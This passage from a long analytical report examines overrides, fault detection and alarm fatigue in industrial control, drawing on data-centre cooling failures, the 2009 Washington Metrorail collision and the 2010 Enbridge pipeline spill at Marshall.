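PLCs often contain protective rules, such as a minimum rest between compressor starts, and a direct switch that bypasses the PLC also bypasses those rules. Connecting the switch to one simple action, such as running the fans at full speed, is therefore safer than giving the operator unprotected control of the whole plant.

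The operator also has to know what state an override will leave the equipment in. A button marked "manual" might freeze a valve at its last position, return it to the old rules or shut the unit down, with very different results in a hot room. Even the two emergency modes in Tokyo, which had clear purposes, were not interchangeable. Purge would have removed hot air, but staff recovered the rooms by setting the equipment to maximum cooling. An override that only delays a problem needs a label showing roughly how long the delay will last.

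Then somebody has to check that the override took effect. This was difficult in Tokyo because the operators monitored the cooling equipment through the control system, and lost most of that view when the system failed. An airflow or temperature sensor with its own wiring and display would show whether the fans had responded, which a message that a command has been sent does not. A technician with a handheld thermometer could make a cruder check, which may be adequate in a small building.

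The last condition is enough time and enough people. If the override fails, staff can save the servers only if

time to notice + time to try the override and check it + (machines × minutes per reset) ÷ crews

is no more than the time until the servers overheat. Suppose they have 30 minutes and 40 machines that take three minutes each to reset. If it takes five minutes to notice the fault and five more to find that the override has failed, 20 minutes remain for 120 minutes of work, so the site needs six crews. If they take another ten minutes to realise that the override failed, it needs twelve. Good confirmation can therefore save a lot of staff.

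These crews also have to be able to reach the equipment, so a manual reset inside a room is a weak override if another safety system can close the room. In June 2021 AWS lost cooling in Frankfurt after a control system failure disabled several air handlers, according to Petri, which quotes Amazon. DatacenterDynamics reports that Amazon said operators would normally have restored the cooling before customers were affected, but a fire suppression system had activated inside the affected section and kept them out.

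### Sydney, 2023: too many chillers to restart

Microsoft's failure in Sydney on 30 August 2023 also involved conventional equipment, but it began with a voltage dip on the utility line at 6:41 pm local time, not a controller bug. iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* reports that the two affected data halls had seven chillers, five running and two on standby. All five running chillers faulted, and only one of the standby units worked. Staff followed the documented emergency procedure but could not restart the faulted chillers.

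According to the timeline in Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023), repeated restarts had still not stabilised the chillers at 9:15 pm. At 9:34 pm, almost three hours after the dip, Microsoft decided to shut down the equipment in both halls. This was also a kind of override, because people who cannot restore the cooling can still remove the source of the heat. A planned shutdown harms the machines less than letting them overheat, but it still interrupts service, and most of the database servers were not back until about 6:30 the next morning.

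DatacenterDynamics reports that Microsoft gave two explanations for the slow restart. In its first review, Microsoft wrote that the night team was too small to restart the chillers in time, and it temporarily raised the team from three people to seven. It later said that there would have been enough staff if they had restarted the chillers in an order based on load, a method it had since adopted. It added that the published figure counted only the staff who looked after power and cooling.

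Both explanations can be true. Suppose the five stopped chillers normally remove 35%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the heat, and a small team has time to restart three. Starting with the largest loads recovers 80% of the cooling, while starting with the smallest recovers 40%. More staff would make the order less important, and a good order would make a small team more useful. But Microsoft has an interest in the second explanation, which is a judgement about what would have happened, not a test result. Either way, the emergency procedure did not suit a failure of this size. A small team that can start a fallback when one chiller trips may be unable to do so when five trip.

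An AI controller could help with the order by keeping a current list of which chillers serve the greatest load. Staff would have to be able to read the list after the controller failed, perhaps even on paper.

### Northern Virginia, 2026: cause unknown

AWS had another overheating failure on 7 May 2026, in northern Virginia. The Stack (2026) reports that AWS first announced the problem at 5:25 pm Pacific time, describing a loss of power during a "thermal event". The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halted trading. AWS moved most traffic away from the affected zone and worked to bring more cooling capacity online. At 10:11 pm AWS was still reporting only gradual progress in restoring cooling, according to longform.social.

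AWS has not published a cause that would show whether a control system failed, an automatic fallback started, or anyone tried an override. As of July 2026, the event was not in AWS's list of post-event summaries, which is reserved for failures that meet certain thresholds of size and effect. The event shows that cooling failures can still stop large data centres, but it is not evidence for or against any particular kind of override.

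### How long staff could run a plant by hand

In Tokyo, staff needed to work by hand for a few hours, but a cyberattack or a failed control system could leave a site without central control for days. In a survey cited in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report by the US industry group OT Cyber Coalition, only 15% of respondents said that their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours (reported by The IT Nerd, 2026, in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*).

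The figure comes from the *2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* by the SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training. SANS surveyed 696 people who work in industrial security and presented the figure on 10 November (SANS, 2026). Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports that SANS asked them whether critical processes could maintain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without the central control system. Besides the 15% who said they were fully capable, 34% said they were partially capable and 40% did not know.

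The 40% may be the more worrying figure, because a site that does not know has probably never tried. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, reports that 29% of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year and 16% have never formally tested them. In 2023, SANS found that 56% had documented and practised a plan for reduced or manual running. Having practised a plan is a much lower bar than keeping up production for two days, so these figures do not show a collapse in readiness over three years.

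All of these answers are people's estimates of their own sites, and seven security vendors sponsored the 2026 survey, several of which sell monitoring tools for industrial networks. The question is also about production, not safe shutdown. A chemical plant that could not run by hand for two days might still be able to shut down by hand in ten minutes, which would be a good override. Manual shutdown is less useful as an override in a data centre, because customers pay to avoid shutdowns.

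SANS also surveyed senior security executives, and all who answered expected production to continue if an attack took over the company's office IT systems. Of these, 62% expected to manage for a time on manual controls. Hinton notes that the executives answered a different question from the practitioners, and that SANS does not give the number who responded. The executives also reported that 83% of their incident exercises require IT security staff to attend, but only 58% require plant managers and front-line operators, who would have to find the failed controllers and reset them.

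## The 2009 Washington Metrorail collision: a missing train among thousands of false alarms

On 22 June 2009 in Washington, D.C., an automatic train control system lost track of a stopped train without anyone knowing, and commanded the train behind it to accelerate to 55 mph. The collision, near Fort Totten station on the Metrorail Red Line, killed nine people, including the second train's operator, and sent 52 to hospital. The control system was conventional automation designed in the early 1970s, not AI. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the accident in *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010).

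### How a section of track detects a train

Metrorail's track had about 3,000 electrical sections called track circuits. A transmitter at one end of each section sends a coded audio-frequency signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. While the signal arrives, the receiver holds up a relay (an electrically operated switch), which indicates that the section is vacant. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal before it reaches the receiver, so the relay drops, which indicates that the section is occupied.

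This design is fail-safe against many faults. If the transmitter fails, the signal stops and the relay drops, so trains stop even though the section is empty. But any signal that resembles the right one will hold the relay up, however it reached the receiver.

In track section B2-304, which was 738 feet long, transistors in the transmitter were producing bursts of unwanted oscillation. The bursts spread through the metal equipment rack and a shared power supply into the receiver. They were synchronized with the real code, so the receiver registered them as the track signal. Since they never passed through the rails, no train could block them. Railway engineers call this a wrong-side failure, a fault that leaves the equipment in a dangerous state.

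The trouble began on 17 June, when a maintenance crew replaced the part that connects the transmitter to the rails. The crew had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% before the relay would pick up. In later tests, section B2-304 detected trains properly at both 30% and 60%, so the fault was easy to overlook. At 55%, the section missed almost every train for five days, or more than 1,000 trains on the usual timetable.

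### How the train disappeared

The losses of detection did no harm while the trains kept rolling. The control system sends speed commands only to sections where it detects a train, and a train that receives no command defaults to 0 mph. Each train therefore began to slow in B2-304, coasted into the next section, was detected again and sped up. Train operators did not report the problem because brief losses of speed commands were common.

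Train 214 was close behind another train, and its operator was driving by hand. It entered B2-304 at about 25 mph, although the system would have allowed 45. The train had six cars and was about 450 feet long. The fail-safe default stopped it entirely inside the section, where the system could not detect it.

| Time (pm) | On the track | On the control centre's screen |
|---|---|---|
| 4:56:41 | The speed command for train 112, behind train 214, drops from 55 mph to 0 | Both trains appear |
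| 4:57:02 | Train 214 is entering B2-304, and train 112 is almost at a stop | Both trains appear |
| 4:57:20 | Train 214 is stationary, and train 112's speed command returns to 55 mph | Train 214 appears in the section it has just left, with a fault symbol; B2-304 looks normal and empty |
| 4:57:39 | Train 112 is accelerating | Train 214 has gone |
| About 4:58 | Train 112 hits train 214 at about 49 mph | Train 112 appears alone |

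The part of the system that set train 112's speed used only current readings and kept no record that a train had been ahead moments earlier. The track curved, so the operator could not see the whole rear of train 214 until she was 470 feet away. She pressed the emergency brake, but the NTSB calculated that even if she had braked instantly at that point, the trains would have collided at about 24 mph.

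### What the control centre's alarms showed

Separate software displayed trains on the control centre's screens and compared neighbouring track sections. If a section read as occupied with no train next to it, the software issued a "failed occupied" alarm. If a section read as vacant when the pattern around it implied a train was there, it issued a "failed vacant" alarm. Each week the control centre received about 5,000 "failed occupied" and 3,000 "failed vacant" alarms, an average of about one every 76 seconds.

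"False" here describes the track section's reading, so an alarm about a false reading could be correct. Most of the alarms came from about 100 sections, many of which flickered between vacant and occupied with no train nearby. The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs Metrorail, had classed these alarms as minor because there were so many. If nobody acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it. A coloured symbol stayed on the affected section only until the readings returned to normal.

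Flickering sections also created more than 1,000 "ghost" trains a week on the screens. The software cleared them by deleting, without an alarm, any train whose readings had all vanished for 30 seconds, and it removed train 214 as well. The fault symbol had not helped either, because it marked the section that train 214 had correctly left, while B2-304 looked normal.

The NTSB concluded that controllers could not have been expected to notice the coming collision or warn either train. The volume of alarms would have "thoroughly desensitized" them, an example of alarm fatigue, which experimenters have since measured. It was also unclear how they should respond to an alarm, and the software restored the normal display, which hid the problem. The NTSB's judgement is fair, because controllers could not change the speed commands between stations and would have had to radio the operator. Train 112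 received its command to accelerate less than 50 seconds before the crash, and train 214 disappeared from the screen about 30 seconds before it.

The five days before the accident offered a much better chance to find the fault. One alarm among 8,000 means little, but a section that fails to detect nearly every train needs urgent attention. Sorting the alarms by section would have separated B2-304 from sections that flickered when no train was there.

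### The warning at Rosslyn in 2005

WMATA had already built a tool that could find this pattern. On 7 June 2005, a 900-foot section of track in the tunnel between Foggy Bottom and Rosslyn stations failed to detect a stopped train. The operator of the next train saw it, realised that his own train was not slowing, and stopped about 50 feet short. When his train entered the same section, it was not detected either, and a third operator stopped about 20 feet behind it. An engineer investigating another fault learned of the emergency braking only because he overheard someone mention it.

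WMATA replaced the Rosslyn section's components without finding a definite cause. After the Fort Totten crash, investigators tested the old equipment and found a similar oscillation. Stored records showed that the section had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least 1988.

The Rosslyn fault led to two safeguards, one of which was a better test for technicians. They had been checking sections of track by laying a shunt, a conductor that imitates a train's axle, across the rails near the transmitter. The fault could leave trains undetected in the middle of a section while detection near the ends stayed almost normal, so a June 2005 bulletin also required them to test with a shunt in the middle.

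Five technicians and one supervisor were interviewed after the Fort Totten crash, and none of them knew of that bulletin. B2-304 still detected a shunt at the transmitter end but missed one in the middle, so it passed the old test and would have failed the new one. The leader of the crew that replaced the part recalled testing three points, but the NTSB's results suggested that none of them was in the middle. A second crew used the old test and saw the section flickering, but took the pass as evidence that it was safe. A repair order stayed open, and nobody acted on it before the crash. The first crew's supervisor told investigators that "the mentality now is move trains."

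The other safeguard was software that searched stored records for lost trains. Its "3-second rule" was that a section must not become vacant less than three seconds after the next one becomes occupied. A four-car train is about 300 feet long and, at the Red Line's limit of 59 mph, takes about 3.5 seconds to pass a point. If the section behind it reads vacant sooner than that, the train must still have been there when the reading changed. The engineers recommended running the software monthly on data from a three-hour peak period, but WMATA could produce no records of regular use. A monthly run could have missed a fault that lasted five days, while daily runs would have had hundreds of chances to catch it.

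The NTSB found that the accident's probable cause included both the faulty equipment and the failure to adopt the better shunt test throughout the system.

### Checking five sections against one another

Each track circuit could report only "vacant" or "occupied". B2-304 had flickered between the two and failed to detect train after train, but its "vacant" reading had the same effect on the speed commands as one from a working circuit. A third value, "unknown", would have let the system act on the evidence that the circuit was faulty.

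The information needed to assign it was already available. A train cannot vanish from the middle of a line, so a train detected in one section must be in that section or a neighbouring one at the next moment. Suppose trains run from section 1 to section 5, section 4 is faulty, and a second train is waiting in section 1. In the table, O means occupied and V means vacant.

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Leading train's true position | Result of the check |
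|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | O | V | O | V | V | In 3 | Consistent |
| B | O | V | O | O | V | Crossing from 3 into 4 | Consistent |
| C | O | V | V | V | V | Entirely in 4 | A train is missing: mark 3 and 4 "unknown" |
| D | O | V | V | V | O | In 5, if it kept rolling | The train is back: clear 3, repair 4 |

At moment C, a controller that uses only the current readings registers all four sections as empty and sends the second train forward. A controller that also uses the readings from moment B can detect that a train is missing. At 55 mph a train covers about 80 feet in a second, so if the readings are a second apart, a 450-foot train can't have left both sections. This controller treats "unknown" as "occupied" and holds the second train.

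If the leading train stops in section 4, moment D never comes and the hold has to remain until somebody finds the train. Metrorail's display software instead treated a long absence as evidence that the train had never existed, which was usually right for flickering sections. Giving more weight to a train whose number a station had recently confirmed might help separate the two cases, though the software could also attach such a number to a ghost.

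The check also needs to count trains. Two trains entered this row and none left, so two must still be there. Without this count, when the second train reaches section 3, the software may identify it as the first and lift the hold. The Fort Totten display made a similar error when it briefly showed train 112 in the section where train 214 had last appeared, well ahead of train 112's true position.

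Metrorail therefore had a crude version of this check, but it was in the display software, which could not stop a train. The speed controls that could stop one lacked the memory needed to detect contradictions between sections. An AI controller that received only the final "vacant" reading would also have been unable to detect the contradiction, however well calibrated it was on data from working sensors.

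The same principle applies to other sensor networks. Water that leaves one pipe has to appear in the next, apart from leaks and storage, and heat that a chiller removes has to appear in the cooling towers. Comparing measurements from both places can catch a faulty sensor even when its readings look plausible.

### Stopping trains on doubt

On 13 July 2009, three weeks after the crash, the NTSB urged WMATA to check the readings in real time and automatically generate alerts when the system no longer detected a train. The alerts were to prompt immediate action, such as stopping trains or restricting their speed. METRO Magazine (2009) reported that the NTSB considered the system vulnerable to a single fault because it had not stopped a train when it no longer detected the one ahead.

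Applying this to the existing alarms would have crippled the service. The week's 3,000 "failed vacant" alarms alone would have stopped trains about 18 times an hour, around the clock. If each stop lasted five minutes, an average of about 1.5 stops would have been in force at any moment, and delays would have spread between lines that share track. Staff under that pressure would probably have looked for ways to switch the protection off.

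Repairs would greatly reduce the disruption from stopping trains for these alarms. Suppose the worst 100 sections cause 80% of them. Repairing those sections would leave 600 alarms a week, or about 86 a day. If a better algorithm then removed nine-tenths of the rest, about nine a day would remain, which a railway might tolerate. WMATA worked on such an algorithm after the crash. The algorithm used the length of each train and section and the limits on acceleration, and it ignored ghost trains.

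Passengers still need protection during repairs. Metrorail already allowed a train without speed commands to continue, with permission, at no more than 14 mph. At that speed a train takes about 36 seconds to cover 738 feet, rather than 9 seconds at 55 mph, and its operator can stop well within 470 feet. A 14 mph limit through B2-304 would have delayed each train by perhaps a minute, including braking and acceleration. Engineers had used a stricter measure at Rosslyn, where they let only one train at a time into a longer stretch of track. Slowing trains at a few suspect sections is a better first step than stopping them at every alarm, provided that managers then repair those sections rather than leave the limit in place.

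WMATA told the NTSB that no commercial product could provide the alerts. It began running the Rosslyn software twice a day. In November 2009 it started developing an automatic version that detected lost trains within minutes and emailed an engineer on call. This could catch a section that had been failing for days, but it was too slow to help when the system had just lost track of a train. WMATA was also considering whether the alarm should cut off speed commands to the affected area, which would have required extensive design and testing.

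METRO Magazine later reported that the NTSB had closed the recommendation on real-time alerts and another to remove all equipment of the faulty type. RT&S's *NTSB closes another WMATA safety recommendation* reports that, more than four years after the crash, WMATA was describing its system for detecting lost trains as an industry first. According to Progressive Railroading's *WMATA complies with three more NTSB safety recommendations* (2014), WMATA had also completed a full analysis of faults that could make the control system lose a train.

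WMATA suspended automatic driving after the crash but still depended on track circuits, because the same speed limits protect manually driven trains. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Audit of Automatic Train Control (ATC) and Signals Program* (2024) found that staff still did not carry out some safety tasks as the procedures required. Engineers generally reviewed maintenance data only after a failure had delayed passengers. Such reviews could miss a section like B2-304, which failed to detect more than 1,000 trains while service kept moving.

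## The 2010 Marshall pipeline rupture: true alarms read as a harmless fault

At 5:58 pm on 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline called Line 6B broke open in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan. The Canadian company Enbridge ran the line from a control room in Edmonton, Alberta. The company's leak detection software, which was conventional automation rather than AI, raised an alarm within five minutes and many more the next morning. The alarms were true, but staff thought a harmless fault had caused them and twice pumped more oil into the broken pipe. They learned of the rupture from a gas company worker, more than 17 hours after it happened.

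The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) puts the spill at 843,444 gallons. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil. Deborah Hersman, who chaired the NTSB, put the cleanup cost at more than $800 million, over five times as much as the next most expensive onshore spill.

The volume of alarms does not explain the failure at Marshall. Enbridge's leak specialists averaged between 1.6 and 4.2 calls per shift in 2010, whereas Metrorail's control centre received thousands of alarms a week.

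### Detecting a leak by balance

Leak detection by balance compares the oil that enters a section of pipe with the oil that leaves it:

imbalance = oil in − oil out − increase in oil stored in the pipe

The amount stored in the pipe changes with pressure, so Enbridge's software estimated it from live readings with a hydraulic model. The NTSB's *Control Room and Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA)* (2012), an earlier factual report, gives the alarm thresholds as about 50 cubic metres over five minutes, 100 over 20 minutes and 300 over two hours. Suppose 125 cubic metres enter in five minutes, 60 leave, and the model estimates that the pipe is holding 5 more than before. The imbalance is 60, enough to trigger the five-minute alarm. The longer periods catch smaller leaks.

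The model assumes that the pipe is full of liquid. If the pressure falls low enough, some of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a gap (column separation). When pumping resumes, the new oil fills the gap before much comes out at the far end. More oil enters than leaves, as it would in a leak, and the model's estimates become unreliable.

Oil that escapes through a hole also leaves a gap, so Enbridge's specialists were probably right that Line 6B had one, but that did not rule out a leak. They needed to know whether the oil had drained to lower parts of the line and into delivery tanks, or spilled onto the ground.

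### Seventeen hours

| Time (Michigan) | Event | Explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5:58 pm | The pipe ruptures in the last minute of a planned shutdown; pressure at Marshall pump station falls to zero | Effects of the shutdown |
| 6:03 pm | A five-minute leak alarm appears, then clears at 6:06 | Column separation |
| 9:25 pm | A resident calls 911 about a strong smell | Firefighters look for natural gas and find none |
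| 4:04 am | Operators restart the line and pump for 59 minutes | Column separation |
| 7:20 am | They restart it again and pump for 32 minutes | Column separation and too little pumping power |
| 10:16 am | A regional manager approves a third start | A computer or instrument fault |
| 11:17 am | A gas company worker reports oil in a creek | A rupture |

The pipe broke within seconds of the operator's commands to stop the pumps, so it was easy to explain the alarms as harmless. The leak alarm then cleared because the oil had stopped flowing, which left no imbalance to measure. Two operators told investigators that the cleared alarm ended their concern about the low pressure, although the pressure at Marshall stayed at zero.

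The shift changed at about 8 pm. The outgoing operator recalled mentioning the leak alarm, but the incoming operator denied hearing about it, and Enbridge did not require a written record. When the new shift restarted the line, leak alarms returned within eight minutes. The operator told a colleague that either the line had drained "or else I'm leaking. One of the two." The specialist responsible for interpreting leak alarms attributed them to column separation. He also found that the software did not show that some valves at another pump station were closed, which gave staff one more reason to distrust the software.

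By the end of the first restart, oil was entering the pipeline at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but only 71,062 gallons had arrived at the far end. The shift lead, who supervised the operators, phoned the on-call supervisor. The supervisor thought they could either treat the problem as a leak or restart the pipeline again. The specialist called the alarms false, and they tried another restart.

The two restarts added about 683,436 gallons, or 81% of the spill. Pressure downstream of Marshall never rose above 4 pounds per square inch (psi), compared with 486 psi just before the rupture.

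Staff also treated a lack of reports as evidence against a rupture. The regional manager doubted there was one because nobody had phoned about it. By then residents had been calling 911 for 13 hours, but the dispatchers never contacted Enbridge. The NTSB concluded that the control room had not sought information from anyone near Marshall, but its own factual report records that a shift lead called an electrician at the pump station that morning. The electrician had found no oil at the station, which was 0.6 miles from the rupture.

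### Two explanations and one alarm

Column separation was a reasonable first guess. Enbridge's records list three leak alarms caused by column separation on Line 6B in the year before the accident. But all three separations occurred well downstream of Marshall. The land at Marshall is fairly flat, and column separation is unlikely there. The shift lead nevertheless told the supervisor that it happened "quite often" at Marshall.

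A restart can also help distinguish the two explanations, because a gap can absorb only a limited amount of oil before the pressure recovers, while a hole can keep losing it. The NTSB factual report records that staff estimated the drained volume at about 630 cubic metres. They had pumped in about 1,600 and received 270 at the other end, leaving 1,330 unaccounted for, more than twice the size of the gap. At that rate the gap should have filled in under half an hour.

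Bayes' rule gives a way to update the odds as this evidence arrives:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the pipe has ruptured ÷ chance of it if the gap is harmless)

Suppose harmless gaps cause 100 alarms like the one at 4:12 am for every one caused by a rupture. The other numbers below are also illustrative, and each row assumes that the observations above it have already happened.

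| Observation | Chance if ruptured | Chance if harmless | Odds of a rupture | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak alarm at restart | – | – | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| No pressure after 10 minutes | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 to 100 | 3% |
| No pressure after 30 minutes, when the gap should be full | 0.9 | 0.06 | 45 to 100 | 31% |
| No pressure after 59 minutes | 0.9 | 0.09 | 450 to 100 | 82% |
| No pressure during the second restart | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1,350 to 100 | 93% |

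With starting odds of 1 to 1,000, the probability of a rupture would still reach 31% by the end of the first restart and 57% by the end of the second. Staff in Edmonton instead explained each new alarm the same way as the last, as if the failure to restore pressure gave them no new information.

A shutdown can make sense even when a rupture is much less likely than a harmless fault. If the odds of a rupture are 3 to 100, stopping is the better choice when pumping into a rupture would cost more than about 33 times as much as an unnecessary stop. That ratio is easy to believe given how expensive this spill was.

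The evidence from the previous evening would have given operators reason to suspect a rupture even sooner. If the sudden fall to zero pressure was 20 times as likely with a rupture as with a harmless gap, the odds of a rupture were already 20 to 100, or a probability of 17%, when the restart began. The night shift looked back only as far as its own restart. An operator on the third shift looked back to the shutdown, found the pressure drop and told his shift lead, which led to the call to the regional manager.

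Enbridge staff later simulated a leak and a column separation, and thought the control room had enough information at the time to identify the leak. But the staff already knew where the leak was, so the exercise is weak evidence of how clear the displays would have been at 4 am.

### The ten-minute rule

Enbridge already required operators to shut down and isolate a line if they could not explain abnormal pressure or flow within ten minutes. It adopted this rule after a pipeline ruptured at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, in March 1991 and spilled 1.7 million gallons. Staff in the Edmonton control room had made the same mistake then, blaming column separation and faulty instruments, and had kept pumping for more than an hour.

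An operator with a wrong explanation could satisfy that wording. Enbridge's procedure for column separation was stricter. If the gap did not close within ten minutes, the operator had to stop the line, and field staff had to look for a leak before anyone restarted it.

In 2010 staff bypassed the ten-minute limit by using a draft procedure that the company had circulated for comment in May. Under the draft, the operator first calculated how long the gap would take to fill, and the ten minutes began only after that time had passed. Staff had used the draft once before, on a line that operators had drained on purpose. On Line 6B, the shift lead calculated that the gap would take about 20 minutes to fill, but the operator pumped for 59.

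Calling a leak alarm false also removed the need for approval to restart the line. If the specialist called the alarm valid, the on-call supervisor or regional management had to approve a restart. The shift lead suggested consulting regional management before the second restart, but the specialist answered, "just call it a false alarm", so the alarm procedure did not require it. One operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the ten-minute limit.

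Obeying the rule would have prevented most of the spill. Ten minutes of pumping at 396,000 gallons an hour is 66,000 gallons. If operators had then stopped for good, the spill would have totaled about 226,000 gallons, roughly a quarter of the actual amount. The other 160,000 gallons in that total had little to do with the restarts, because a stopped pipeline can still drain through a hole.

### Handing over the competing explanations

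Enbridge's software left every decision to people, and at least six of them discussed the second restart or the reasons for it. This did not help much because the supervisor received a conclusion, column separation, instead of the evidence for and against it. Responsibility was also unclear. The specialists' instructions left the decision to restart with the operator, and the night specialist thought checking the pressures was the operator's job. The operator, who was running three other pipelines, expected the specialist and shift leads to check them.

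A controller that defers to an operator should therefore give at least two explanations, and say what observation would distinguish them and by when to expect it. At 4:12 am, the message could have read, "If this is a harmless gap, pressure should recover by 4:35. If it is a rupture, pressure will stay near zero. Pressure at Marshall has been zero since 5:58 pm." An operator could have checked this without understanding the hydraulic model. The American Petroleum Institute's 2007 guidance, which the NTSB quotes, described automatic evaluation of an alarm's cause as desirable.

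AI could help estimate these probabilities, but a detector trained only on Enbridge's records would have learned from many harmless gaps and very few ruptures. Engineers would have to add simulated ruptures and check that the detector had not learned the staff's habit of blaming column separation.

If nobody can tell in time whether an alarm indicates a leak or a harmless fault, the default should be to stop pumping, and a plausible reason to continue should not be enough to override it. Software could start the clock at the first alarm and count pumping time across restarts, since a 10-minute limit that resets with each start would allow an hour of pumping over six starts. The clock should reset only for new evidence, such as a report from someone who has walked the line, rather than for a new calculation. At Marshall, the regional manager could have sent someone but decided against it.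 The person who approves a restart should not be the one under pressure to deliver the oil.

Automatic stops also carry risks. Line 6B ruptured about 45 seconds after the operator raised the pressure at a downstream valve as part of a normal shutdown, although the pressure stayed within its limit. A default stop therefore has to be a controlled sequence that engineers have tested.

After the spill, Enbridge banned operators and supervisors from overriding approved procedures and re-emphasised the ten-minute limit. It also told its specialists to report only whether a leak alarm was valid. This stops them from proposing a cause and a remedy, but the operator still gets a very short answer, and "not valid" could hide the same mistake that "false" did.

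### Training, teamwork and organisation

The NTSB also found problems with training and teamwork that a better display would not have fixed. Enbridge trained its operators mainly as individuals, and operators, specialists and shift leads never trained together. The simulators did not include alarms from the leak detection software. Operators had to requalify every three years, but the specialists, shift leads and supervisors who advised them did not. The NTSB concluded that the specialist had become the team's leader in practice, because the supervisor deferred to his explanation.

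Investigators also criticised the company's management for expanding the control room rapidly without objectively assessing the effect on safety. The company's safety programme covered injuries to workers, but not control room decisions or the condition of the pipe. An inspection in 2005 had detected the defect that later ruptured, but Enbridge had not repaired it. The control room's decisions after the rupture made the spill much larger.

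Enbridge's chief executive, Patrick Daniel, called the investigation fair. InsideClimate News' *Federal Agency Blames 'Complete Breakdown of Safety at Enbridge'* (2012) quotes him as saying that "you can have a safety culture and still have an accident". This is a poor defence of Enbridge, even if it is true in general, because the company wrote a rule after 1991 and then let staff get used to breaking it.

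### What later US rules changed

The US issued a rule on pipeline control rooms in December 2009, but companies did not yet have to comply when Line 6B ruptured. The current version, *Control room management* in the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires companies to record shift handovers, review false alarms every month, and document why any departure from the required procedures was necessary for safety.

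Amendments in 2017 dealt more directly with what went wrong in Edmonton. Companies must now train operators alongside the people they work with, and define the roles and qualifications of anyone who can overrule an operator. *Staying Current on Regulations*, by the consultancy Pipeline Performance Group, notes that the qualifications are harder to define than the roles. The rule does not set a time limit like Enbridge's for stopping a line when the cause of an alarm is in doubt.

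The federal pipeline regulator, PHMSA, did add a time limit in its rule *Valve Installation & Rupture Detection Standards* (2022), which gives companies 30 minutes to act after they observe or hear of a release that may be a rupture. The rule also requires valves that close remotely or automatically, or an equivalent, on most new or entirely replaced pipelines at least six inches wide. Line 6B already had remote valves, and staff closed them within about a minute of the gas worker's call. They had not closed them sooner because they saw no reason to, and a 30-minute limit may not help if staff explain away the signs that should trigger it.

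The requirement to phone the emergency services might have helped more. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2022) requires companies to contact 911 call centres as soon as they are notified of a potential rupture. If Enbridge had called when the alarms returned at 4:12 am, it would have reached dispatchers who had been receiving complaints about the smell since the previous evening.

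## Experiments on false alarms and graded warnings

The staff at Marshall had seen harmless leak alarms before, which made it easier to dismiss the true ones. Any detector for rare faults will produce mostly false alarms unless it is extremely accurate, so its operators will learn to dismiss alarms too.

### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

Faults can be much rarer than in the earlier example, where 10 of 8,640 readings contained one. Suppose a fault is present in only 1 of every 10,000 checks, and a detector is right 99% of the time, both when there is a fault and when there isn't. A million checks would come out like this:

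| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are true, or about 1%. Engineers call this share the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = hp ÷ (hp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the share of checks with a fault, h is the share of faults the detector catches, and f is the share of normal checks that set off a false alarm.

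Catching the one missed fault would hardly change the result. The false alarm rate f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% for half the alarms to be true. Requiring two such detectors to agree would achieve this, giving about 98 true alarms and 100 false ones, but only if their errors were independent.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

A company with many buildings might have 1,000 controllers reporting to one control room. If each raises one false alarm a week, the operator gets about six an hour (1,000 ÷ 168 hours). Even that rate requires good detectors. A controller that checks every five minutes makes 2,016 checks a week, so the 99% detector would raise about 20 false alarms a week. Across 1,000 controllers, that is about 120 an hour.

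The usual reference for alarm rates is EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems* (fourth edition, 2024), a guide from an association of industrial equipment users. According to the equipment maker ABB, the guide's benchmark is less than one alarm in ten minutes during steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. In separate advice on checking an alarm system, ABB simplifies another standard, ISA-18.2, to the same steady rate of six alarms per operator hour. That rate is a target, and the magazine Chemical Engineering reports that both EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2 put the most an operator can manage over the long term at 12 an hour. It adds that the targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped to write them, so they are informed judgements rather than measured limits of human attention.

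In the example, false flags from the AI are enough to reach the target, which leaves no room for alarms from pumps and chillers. The average is also a good guide only if the flags arrive evenly. Controllers in the same city share the same weather, and if 20 of the 1,000 flag an unusual reading in the same ten minutes of a heatwave, the operator has an alarm flood. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of a flood.

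Real plants have run far above these rates. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, describes a conventionally automated Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. Its operators routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day, or 13 to 17 an hour. During one incident there were 8,500. At a petrochemical plant that the note also describes, nine alarms produced 85% of alarm activity. One of them, which was badly set, went off 921 times in a week, or about 5.5 times an hour, nearly reaching an operator's target rate by itself.

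This concentration helps engineers, because they can fix nine alarms. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) warns that meeting EEMUA 191 may require a tenfold cut in alarms, and that organisations struggle to achieve this while keeping operators aware of the plant's condition.

### Two and a half million hospital alarms

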